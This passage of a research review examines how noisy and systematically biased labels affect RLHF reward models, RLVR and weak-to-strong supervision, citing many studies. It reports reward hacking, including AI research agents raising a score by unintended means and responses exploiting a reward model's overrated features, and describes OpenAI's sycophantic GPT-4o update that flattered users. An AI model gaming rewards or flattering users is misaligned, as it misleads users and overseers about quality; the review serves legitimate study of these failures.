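A larger gain came from changing the reward model itself. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built a model that scores a response by adding up a small number of non-negative features. Trained on 40,000 pairs with 40% label noise, it beat the standard Bradley-Terry model by up to 16.7% and did about as well as that model did with 10% to 20% noise. But it was also 5 to 13 points ahead on three tests with no added noise, so much of the gain probably comes from better generalisation, including less reliance on length, which a loss designed for random flips doesn't address.

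### Preference pairs compared with hashtags

Replacing a quarter of the hashtags on a billion Instagram images lowered the accuracy of Mahajan and colleagues' network by about two points. The preference experiments above used between 20,000 and 161,000 human-labelled pairs, at least 6,000 times fewer examples, so they had far less data to average out errors.

Random errors also do more damage to preference labels than to hashtags, because a preference label has only two possible values. Flipping a quarter of the preference labels halves the right answer's lead, whereas replacing a quarter of the hashtags at random leaves the right tag with about three-quarters of its lead over any single rival.

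The number of passes is similar. The Instagram networks were trained for about two passes over their data, while Nishimori and colleagues used one, Duan and colleagues two and *Beyond Binary Preferences* five. Preference training also starts from a language model already trained on trillions of words. The model has to learn which responses people prefer among those it can already write, and that may not take many labels. These two conditions probably explain why flip rates of up to 30% do so little harm with so few pairs.

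### Wrong answers in reasoning training

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about wrong labels in a related kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives a reward of 1 to attempts whose final answer matches a stored answer and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A wrong stored answer is the equivalent of a wrong label.

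In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a 2025 experiment in which a model had learned almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Of 20 "wrong" answers they checked, eight were right. The checking program had rejected these because their format was unexpected or because the problem had several solutions and the dataset listed only one. They removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers, which left 12,769 problems, and repeated the training.

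When every stored answer was wrong, the model scored 8.5% to 10% lower on three sets of competition problems than after training on correct answers. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. When half were wrong, five more elaborate algorithms, including one that corrected for errors using the true error rate, did no better than the basic one.

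They also studied real human errors in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced some of the reference answers used in training with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, most of their models did nearly as well as with correct answers. Qwen models, which had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, held up on maths and science with 70% replaced. Llama models, and Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles, got worse once 50% were replaced.

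Part of the disagreement is over how to describe similar results. If Zhu and Kang's loss grew evenly with the share of wrong answers, a 30% share would produce a loss of about 3%, which other researchers might well call close to the result from clean data. Zhu and Kang's most alarming figures come from data in which between half and all of the answers were wrong, and several of Rahman and colleagues' models also failed at those error rates.

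The two studies also differ in design. Rahman and colleagues don't report rechecking their wrong answers. If 16% of them were actually right, as in the data that Zhu and Kang cleaned, a nominal 30% error rate would really be about 25%. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 tries, so the remaining correct answers were all useful. Zhu and Kang used problems that their model had got wrong when the dataset was built, so theirs were probably harder.

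The most important difference may be how much the models needed the labels. In Rahman and colleagues' maths experiments, a small Qwen model gained about 30 points on a standard test after training on eight problems, and training on 2,048 problems did no better at the same stage. If eight correct answers are enough, corrupting 30% of 2,048 still leaves more than 1,400 correct ones. The Llama models learned much more from 512 problems than from eight, and they were less robust to wrong answers. The models' tolerance of wrong answers in these experiments seems to come from skills they acquired in pretraining. When Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama model further pretraining on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, it could learn with 70% of the answers wrong.

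It also matters whether the same error repeats. Zhu and Kang's model trained entirely on wrong answers peaked about a third of the way through training and then declined, while the one trained on correct answers kept improving. They contrast their results with a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues, in which models learned well although 40% of the rewards were flipped at random. A wrong stored answer gives the same wrong reward every time, but in the 2025 experiment a problem that gave a wrong reward on one attempt could give a right one on the next, so the errors averaged out within each problem.

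A preference label, like a stored answer, is fixed in the dataset, so a second pass repeats its error instead of averaging it out. A wrong stored answer is rewarded only if the model happens to produce it, whereas every flipped preference pair rewards a worse response that is already in the data.

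## What happens when preference errors are systematic?

Nearly every experiment in the last section flipped labels in ways no model could predict from the responses. To test predictable errors, researchers need labels that are wrong in a consistent way, and correct labels to check them against. OpenAI built such a test in 2023 by using a small language model as the annotator.

### A small model as the annotator

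Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, and put a weak model in the people's place. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels to find the best it could do (the ceiling). Their main measure was:

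performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a side experiment with ImageNet photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that scored 56.6%. A newer network scored 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels it therefore beat AlexNet by 7.6 points, or 42% of the 18.3-point gain it made with correct labels.

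The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. On 22 text-classification tasks, the largest students often recovered over 50% of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered from almost nothing to over 40%, and larger students recovered less. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels in that data were human preferences, so the scores measure agreement with the people who gave them, including any habits those people shared.

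When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on preferences often rose at first and then fell well before the end of one pass over the data. The students hadn't seen any pair twice, so they must have been learning how the supervisor would label new pairs. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that only fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor would therefore make the problem worse.

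Copying explains only a small part of the poor result on preferences, though. Students recovered about five more percentage points when the researchers stopped training at the best moment, which they could find only by using the correct labels. Even then, the students never came close to the ceiling. The large model's knowledge of what people prefer may have been hard to draw out with labels. That would fit the best result on this task, which came from first fine-tuning the models on the task's text without labels.

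### One error rate, six kinds of error

Burns and colleagues suspected that the damage depended on how easily the student could predict the errors. Their simplest test used science questions and linear classifiers on frozen features. The supervisor saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it did hardly better than the supervisor. They then flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and the student trained on them was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged away the random errors but kept the predictable ones.

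They then made six sets of labels for each of several text datasets, all with the same share of wrong labels:

- the weak supervisor's own labels
- correct labels, flipped on random examples
- correct labels, flipped on the longest prompts
- correct labels, flipped on the shortest prompts
- correct labels, flipped where the ceiling model was least confident
- correct labels, flipped where the ceiling model was most confident and right

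Students trained on the supervisor's own labels often improved for a while and then began to copy its errors. When labels were flipped on the longest prompts instead, the copying started much sooner. When labels were flipped at random, accuracy often improved throughout training because the students never learned the errors. Burns and colleagues chart the scores for the other sets but don't discuss them individually.

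The condition that Menon and colleagues proved, an error rate below one half on every example, explains the contrast. Random flips meet it. But if a quarter of the labels are wrong and they all fall on the longest quarter of the prompts, the error rate is 100% there and zero elsewhere. A student that learns these labels perfectly is right 75% of the time and recovers none of the lost accuracy. The two sets based on confidence differ because the ceiling model had little knowledge for wrong labels to override where it was unsure, whereas the wrong labels in the last set contradict what it knew best.

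In a more extreme test, the researchers ended every prompt with a sentence giving the supervisor's verdict, so the student could match the labels just by repeating it. Recovery on the text tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%. They repeated the test with the confidence loss, a training method that rewards the student for confident answers even when they contradict the labels. On the original tasks, this method had raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. With the verdict in the prompt, recovery using the confidence loss averaged about 5%.

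### Why larger students copied less

However, larger student models agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn those errors. If the same were true of human errors, larger reward models would be less affected by a biased dataset.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that helps to explain this. For a task where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference, they showed that:

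student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Misfit is the error that remains between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, so if the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. The proof assumes unlimited data, a student that finds the best fit to the labels, and a set of possible students that includes the right answer and every average of two of its members. Training only a final linear layer meets the last of these conditions. A student that can reproduce all of the supervisor's errors has no misfit, so the theorem does not guarantee that it improves on the supervisor.

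The error rate alone therefore can't predict how a student will do. In an example from *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The groups differ only in whether the student can represent the largest part of their error. Likewise, the length habit in the invented dataset did harm because the student could represent it.

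According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), theorists have credited the student's success to its greater capacity, to stronger constraints on its training, or to stopping training before it learns the errors. None of these would help much against an error as simple as favouring the longer response. Burns and colleagues also warn that their students may have lacked the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes, while future models will have learned a lot about how people behave. Language models are trained on millions of arguments that persuaded people for bad reasons, so human errors may be among the easiest for them to predict.

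### Weak labels for preferences since 2023

Later experiments with preference data have reported better recovery, but the gains don't always carry over to other data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reward models with one to two billion parameters to label preference pairs for training eight-billion-parameter models. They trained the larger models on one dataset and tested them on others that cover the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. On the training dataset, the larger models often came close to the ceiling. In one case, a larger model beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on its training dataset but by only 0.52 on another.

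Their results also show that the usual measure, the share of the gap recovered, can exaggerate small gains. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its own dataset, which can happen only if the supervisor and the ceiling were almost equally accurate, so dividing by the gap inflated a small gain. The same student scored slightly below its supervisor on another dataset. Le and colleagues got the best overall balance by penalising the student for moving too far from its pretrained internal features. Even so, one student trained this way on HelpSteer3, a set of human ratings, was 2.6 points less accurate than its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Copied errors may not be the only cause, because the datasets had different annotators and instructions, and some of their labels may conflict.

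Anthropic reported a much larger gain in 2026. Two of its researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on chat preferences, with a model of half a billion parameters supervising one of four billion, and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of its Claude model then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. But the copies could have a server score their attempts, a check that developers who supervise with weak labels normally lack. Anthropic also reports unanticipated reward hacking, in which attempts raised the score by unintended means. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

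### A bias on part of the prompts

Could enough labels overcome a bias that affects only some prompts? Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to prove a limit. A share α of prompts belongs to a "hard" slice. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which response is better on that slice. On those prompts, labels pick the better response with probability 1/2 + ε in the first world and 1/2 − ε in the second. On all other prompts, labels are coin flips. A learner may ask for up to n labels and must then choose responses without knowing which world it is in. Gaikwad's bound on its loss in the worse of the two worlds is:

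loss ≥ (γ / 4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

Here γ is the loss from choosing the worse response throughout the slice. If the slice covers 5% of prompts and ε is 0.1, κ is about 0.081. With 1,000 labels, the learner's loss is at least 0.4% of γ. With the 161,000 pairs of HH-RLHF, the bound is practically zero. The paper's formula allows the gap to close as labels accumulate, despite the subtitle "Why the Gap Always Wins".

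The set-up supports a much stronger conclusion. Take a prompt in the slice with responses A and B. In the first world, A is better and 60% of labels are correct, so 60% favour A. In the second, B is better but only 40% of labels are correct, so 60% again favour A. Gaikwad's proof compares how often labels match the truth, which differs between the worlds, but the learner has access only to which response each label favours. So no number of labels can distinguish the two worlds, and any learner loses at least half of γ in one of them.

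An oracle that flags which prompts belong to the slice would not solve the problem either, although Gaikwad claims it would. The learner would collect labels on flagged prompts and follow the majority, but the majority picks A in both worlds. If the procedure worked, reducing the loss to 1% of γ in the example above would take about 230 labels, which means going through about 4,600 prompts. Besides knowing where the bias lies, the developer needs to know which way it points or be able to get correct labels there.

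Even so, knowing where the errors are would save a good deal of money. In Gaikwad's two worlds, a single correct label from the slice would show which world is the real one. Real slices are more varied, but a developer who could flag 5% of HH-RLHF would have about 8,000 pairs for experts to check instead of 161,000. Gaikwad's assumption of coin flips outside the slice is unrealistic, but it doesn't affect the result because the two worlds agree there. Gaikwad describes simulations that would test the theory but reports no results from them.

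Another theoretical paper, *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), treats human feedback as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information about what people value. If the channel's capacity is fixed, extra labels can't reduce the error below a certain level, and a powerful learner will go on to fit regularities in the feedback itself. The result assumes that capacity stays fixed however many people give feedback, which is reasonable for errors that annotators share.

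### Errors that cancel in a comparison

Some systematic errors do no harm to preference data. A reward model learns from the difference between two scores, so any error that adds the same amount c to both responses disappears:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

A harsh annotator who marks everything down still ranks the responses correctly. So does one who dislikes the subject of a prompt and marks down every answer to it. These biases also cancel out in datasets that collect a separate rating for each response, if developers compare only ratings by the same person.

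*Beyond Binary Preferences* seems to offer experimental evidence that reward models tolerate systematic error more generally. Its reward model learned from HelpSteer2, where annotators rate how much better one response is than the other on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. The paper compares the random labels described in the last section with "systematic shift noise", which moves a label by one level. When between a quarter and all of the labels were shifted, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing all the labels at random reduced it to 53.2%.

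However, the shift isn't systematic in the sense used here, because each affected label is equally likely to move up or down. A move of one level also can't reverse a preference. It can only turn "slightly better" into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, or change how strong a preference is. The result shows that a reward model tolerates small random errors in the recorded strength of preferences.

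The same noise would arise if every annotator rated the first response one level too high and the developer shuffled the order. Shuffling wouldn't turn a shift towards the longer response into this kind of noise. The study credits its robustness to the cut-off points between levels, which the model learns along with the scores. But the version it tested had to place these points symmetrically around zero, so it could adjust to annotators who exaggerate all their preferences but not to annotators who lean one way.

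### Optimising against the errors

A shared error that doesn't cancel gives one response credit that the other doesn't get. In the simplest case, the reward model's score has two parts:

score = quality + b × feature

The feature is something unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone, and b measures how strongly the reward model favours it. Reward models do learn such features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several of them to the training data of widely used reward models and suggests that standard training can magnify slight patterns in that data.

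An image classifier with this kind of error makes it only when it happens to be given a photograph that triggers it. But developers train a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, so training pushes the language model towards responses the reward model overrates.

The simplest form of this search is best-of-n, where the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and the feature vary independently from one response to the next, both following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let m(n) be the average of the largest of n draws from such a curve. The response that wins then has, on average:

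quality = m(n) / √(1 + b²)

feature = b × m(n) / √(1 + b²)

Searching through more responses raises both, in the ratio 1 to b. If b is 0.5, the chosen response has about 11% less quality than one chosen by a perfect reward model, however many responses the developer compares.

A rare feature with a large b does far more harm. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick, such as an invented citation that looks authoritative, which adds 10 points to the score without improving quality, and the reward model is otherwise perfect. The table compares the two errors, with quality and the common feature in standard deviations above the average response.

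| Responses compared | Quality, no error | Quality, common feature (b = 0.5) | Amount of common feature | Quality, rare trick (b = 10) | Winners with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 1.52 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 2.27 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.44 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 100% |

With the trick, the quality of the winning response rises and then falls as the search covers more responses. By 10,000 responses, nearly every winner contains the trick, so the search is in effect comparing only the ten or so responses that have it.

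The usual accuracy test would favour the wrong reward model. On randomly chosen pairs of responses, the model with the common feature picks the better one 85% of the time. The model with the rare trick is right 99.9% of the time, because it errs only when the trick appears in the worse response alone, which happens in one pair in 1,000. Yet when each model picks the best of 1,000 responses, the 85% model's choice has more than twice the quality. An error this rare would make almost no difference to an image classifier's score.

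Small biases shared by many annotators reduce quality less but still change how responses read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect reward-model training to absorb these biases and optimisation to make them more visible. The three-point shift in their example corresponds to a score difference of 0.12 in the Bradley-Terry model. If b is 0.12, choosing the best of 1,000 responses loses less than 1% of the quality, but the chosen response will have more of the favoured feature than about 65% of ordinary responses.

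### Measurements of over-optimisation

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as the gold reward, in place of human annotators, and trained other reward models on its choices. They then optimised against those models and tracked the gold reward. To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is about ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 responses. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward from best-of-n followed:

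gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The gold reward rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the trained reward model's score continues to rise. The early rise matches m(n) in the example above, which grows roughly like √(2 ln n) for large n.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold reward was a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain in gold reward grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises only from 2.5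 to 3.6 over that range. A fit using the plain logarithm was nearly as good, so the exact form is uncertain, but under either one each further gain takes many times more data. Their theory also suggests that a developer with 500 times as many comparisons can optimise further by about ln(500), or 6.2, units of KL divergence.

In both studies the labels agreed with the gold reward, apart from ties and the tests that added noise, so over-optimisation can happen without wrong labels. A reward model that is too small or trained on too few comparisons makes errors, and the search selects responses it overrates. More comparisons reduce such errors. Aouad and colleagues also tried Bradley-Terry noise, which made 33.6% of the labels disagree with the gold reward. The gain still grew slowly with the number of comparisons, though the fit was slightly looser. But under this noise the better response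 in each pair is more likely to be preferred, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of shared bias. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with real human preferences for later work.

With a shared bias, more data would reduce the reward model's own errors but leave b in place. A developer who followed the rule above would optimise harder as the dataset grew, and so push the favoured feature further. Dropping the separate reward model, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how quality also declines when developers push DPO too far.

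In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining the scores of several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Models trained on the same labels can all learn the same bias.

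## Has training on large, weakly labelled preference data worked?

Forum votes are the closest counterpart to hashtags in preference data. Millions of people vote on answers for their own reasons, the votes are free to developers, and the voters share tendencies such as preferring long answers. Since 2021, several teams have trained reward models on millions of these votes. This has helped most as a first stage before training on careful labels, and it has helped large models more than small ones. It has helped least on questions of taste.

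### Pretraining on forum votes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic added a stage between a model's ordinary pretraining and its training on human preference labels. In this stage, called preference model pretraining, the model learned from 8.3 million pairs to score text.

Most of the pairs (5.8 million) came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. An answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one if the person who asked had accepted it. Seven and eight upvotes both give a score of 3, while 30 give 5. The researchers sampled two answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. Another 1.1 million pairs were Reddit comments from hand-picked forums, with the more upvoted comment labelled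 as better. The remaining 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where editors often undo suspected vandalism, and the restored text was labelled as better than the vandalised version.

Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on small sets of comparisons covering summaries, common sense and moral judgments. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, models of more than about a billion parameters were clearly more accurate if they had gone through the forum stage. The advantage was smaller with 5,000 pairs. Models below that size didn't seem to benefit from the forum stage.

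Models that learned from the forum votes only to tell the better text from the worse one did well after fine-tuning on a few pairs, but with more pairs they fell behind models that had skipped the forum stage. Askell and colleagues suspect that the forum-trained models had learned shortcuts, such as judging by the length of the text. The forum stage helped consistently when models also learned to write the better text of each pair.

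Models also did better when pretraining taught them less of the forum's ranking. When the researchers replaced each comparison of two answers with separate judgments that one was good and the other bad, accuracy rose by about five points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and by two after 5,000. Their explanation is that models have to unlearn a detailed ranking if the next task ranks things differently. To check, they pretrained models on made-up rankings of symbols and then fine-tuned them on a different ranking. The more the two rankings disagreed, the less pretraining helped, and beyond a certain point it was worse than no pretraining. So weakly labelled preferences can do harm even when they contain no errors, if the people who gave them wanted something different.

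Anthropic kept the forum stage when it trained reward models on HH-RLHF the following year.

### Labels made by rules

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tried labelling pairs of responses with simple rules instead of votes from people who had read them. Separate rules picked the response that was longer, was harder to read, had more numbers, used fewer different words or sounded more positive. For HH-RLHF, the researchers also counted offensive and harmful words. A statistical model called Snorkel combined the rules' outputs into one label for each pair.

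On HH-RLHF, the combined label matched the human choice 53% of the time. By the formula for random errors, about 280 such labels are worth one clean label. In one failure, the prompt was a question about when Nebraska joined the union. One response gave the correct year, 1867, and the other was "What year?", but the rules rated the second response higher.

The researchers trained a small reward model on part of each dataset's original labels, then added rule-made labels, starting with those Snorkel was most confident about. With 7,236 or 14,472 original labels from HH-RLHF, the added labels didn't improve the score. With 1,448, adding 1,051 rule-made labels raised it from 53.1% to 54.1%, and adding more lowered it again. That gain is probably due to chance. By the formula, the added labels were worth about four clean ones (perhaps a few more, since Snorkel was most confident about them),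 and the scores varied erratically between settings.

The results on UltraFeedback, whose original labels came from GPT-4, show more clearly that adding too many weak labels can hurt. A model trained on 2,419 of the GPT-4 labels scored 61.3%. Adding 1,890 labels generated by rules raised the score to 63.4%, but adding 21,242 instead lowered it to 59.3%.

The exception was MT-Bench, which has only 989 human-labelled training pairs. Hauptvogel and colleagues had two language models write about 24,000 new pairs of responses, which they then labelled with the rules. Adding 16,522 of these raised the score from 71.2% to 78.2%. But the test had only 386 comparisons, labelled by the same group of voters. Those voters chose the longer response about 70% of the time, so a reward model that had only learned to favour length would have done well on the test too.

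### Fifteen million pairs from StackExchange

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of training on forum votes. The Qwen team at Alibaba, with colleagues at Fudan University, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange replies, showing each model each pair once. They labelled the pairs by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), counting the asker's acceptance as one more upvote. Most posts have only one reply, so they can't form a pair.

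Before the main run, the team compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table shows how often the resulting models gave the better of two responses the higher score. RewardBench is a widely used mixture of tests. RM-Bench includes answers with planted factual errors, and the last column uses visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chatbot Arena votes |
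|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 62.8% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.9% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% | 55.1% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Quora, filtered by a reward model | 85.4% | 74.4% | 62.2% |

Switching from Quora to StackExchange data raised the RewardBench score by 15 points without adding any pairs. Votes on mathematics answers alone were about as useful as votes from the whole site, so subject matter made little difference, whereas the benefit in the Instagram study came from matching the labels to the target task. Wang and colleagues attribute the 15-point gain to StackExchange's stricter moderation. It may matter as much that voters on a mathematics site can often check whether an answer is right.

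The Quora result also improved sharply when the team kept only the pairs on which an existing reward model agreed with the votes. The same improvement would occur even if the votes were random, because the kept pairs would still match the reward model's preferences, so it doesn't show that the filter removed bad labels. Models trained on discarded StackExchange pairs scored only 16% to 20% on RewardBench, so they had learned roughly the reverse of what the kept pairs teach. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the discarded votes were real preferences and not noise. But they had selected those pairs for contradicting the reward model, so models trained on them would learn roughly the reverse of its preferences in either case.

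### Three kinds of test, three results

As training went on, the Qwen team tracked the loss on twelve test sets, which fell into three groups.

The loss fell steadily for all three sizes of model on tests where the worse response reads well but has a planted flaw, which may be an error, a drift off the subject or an omission. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models misjudge such responses partly because they were trained on too little data.

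On tests with right answers, such as mathematics, programming and science questions, only the largest model improved on all of them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones.

On tests of taste, the loss soon stopped falling or rose, regardless of model size. Chatbot Arena visitors, HelpSteer2's annotators and GPT-4 provided the labels for these tests.

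Part of this last result may come from a limit of the tests. If people split 65 to 35 on every pair, even a perfect model can't get its loss below 0.65, and a model that guesses scores 0.69, so there is little room to improve. That limit can't explain a rising loss, though, which means the model was becoming more confident in preferences the judges didn't share.

The Qwen team thinks style explains much of the conflict. When they used a regression to add the effects of length and formatting to each model's scores, the results changed a lot on Arena votes and GPT-4's labels but barely changed on HelpSteer2, where annotators worked under strict guidelines. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on Arena votes, but neither improved with more forum data, so style can't be the whole explanation.

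In a test of the models' usefulness, the best amount of training data depended on the judge. A language model wrote 256 answers to each question, a forum-trained reward model picked one, and an AI judge rated it. More training on forum votes led the reward models to pick shorter answers. On AlpacaEval, whose judge tends to reward length, the largest reward model did best after 600,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose instructions ask the judge to value conciseness, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

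### Does more data cure a length bias?

The models became less sensitive to length as they trained on more data, which looks like evidence against the argument that adding data can't remove a shared bias. To find out why this happened, the Qwen team split held-out forum pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter reply. Very early in training, the model picked the winner 82% of the time when the longer reply had won, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. With more data, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

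The team also measured how strongly reply length correlated with the voters' choices and with the models' choices. Voters tended to choose longer replies, and the models showed a stronger tendency to do so. The gap between the two correlations shrank with more data and larger models but did not disappear.

We should expect a model that has learned little to favour longer replies more strongly than voters do. Suppose voters choose the longer reply 60% of the time. A model that can measure only length does best by always choosing the longer reply, which makes it right on 60% of pairs. As it learns from more data to recognise correct code or a clear explanation, it relies less on length.

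We can't conclude from this that more data corrects the voters' own bias. The test labels were also votes, so when most voters wrongly favour a long reply, a model that copies them is scored as correct. Wang and colleagues don't regard the preference for long replies as an error, because a longer reply usually took more effort and may well be better. We can't tell from forum votes whether voters favour length itself or the better answer. That would take pairs in which somebody had checked the answers or had changed the length without changing the content.

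The tests with planted flaws are better evidence, since the correct choice in them doesn't depend on a vote. Improvement on these tests means that the majority of StackExchange voters usually prefer sound answers to polished wrong ones. It provides little evidence about questions on which most voters would be fooled.

### Fewer careful labels needed

Like Askell and colleagues, the Qwen team fine-tuned the forum-trained models on more carefully labelled data. They compared three datasets for this stage. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 human-labelled pairs, UltraFeedback has about 100,000 pairs rated by GPT-4, and RLHFlow has about 800,000 pairs. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, adjusted for style, without and with the forum stage.

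| Fine-tuning set | Code answers | Maths answers | Planted flaws | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 60.8% → 69.3% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 83.1% → 89.8% | 64.8% → 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 65.1% → 66.9% |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 72.2% → 73.5% | 79.4% → 83.0% | 87.9% → 87.5% | 68.1% → 68.9% |

The gains were largest with the smallest fine-tuning set, just as hashtags had helped most when clean labels were few. They were also much larger on questions with right answers than on people's votes. On safety tests, the forum stage made no consistent difference to the largest model's results.

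Without the forum stage, the model fine-tuned on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs did worse than the one fine-tuned on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs on 13 of the 18 accuracy tests. With the forum stage, it did better than the same UltraFeedback model on 16 of the 18. Training on 15 million forum votes therefore helped more than using 100,000 pairs instead of 7,000. This comparison is only approximate, because the small dataset has human labels and the larger one has GPT-4's.

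The team also used the two kinds of reward model to train a chatbot. Training the reward model on forum votes first raised the chatbot's scores on Alibaba's own tests by between 1 and 8 points, the most on coding and the least on open questions. On public tests, the chatbot gained about two points on Arena-Hard and almost nothing on AlpacaEval.

Wang and colleagues conclude that for matters of taste, better ways of collecting judgments would help more than further scaling.

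### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT

The experiments above mostly used careful labels after the votes. In April 2025 OpenAI used a similar kind of weak label later in training, for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

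According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chatbots on a combination of reward signals. Its GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also writes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the shift towards flattery worse. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

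OpenAI hasn't isolated the effect of the clicks. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The clicks do carry some information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people who have just been told they are right may click thumbs-up even if they are wrong, and training on the clicks could turn that small bias into an obvious habit in the model.

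OpenAI's tests largely missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good but didn't measure flattery, and users in a small comparison liked the new model. Those users shared the taste that had produced the clicks, so the comparison couldn't reveal the bias. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user results. It has since called this the wrong decision, and said it would add tests for flattery and let such concerns block a release even when user comparisons look good.

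### Checking forty million pairs

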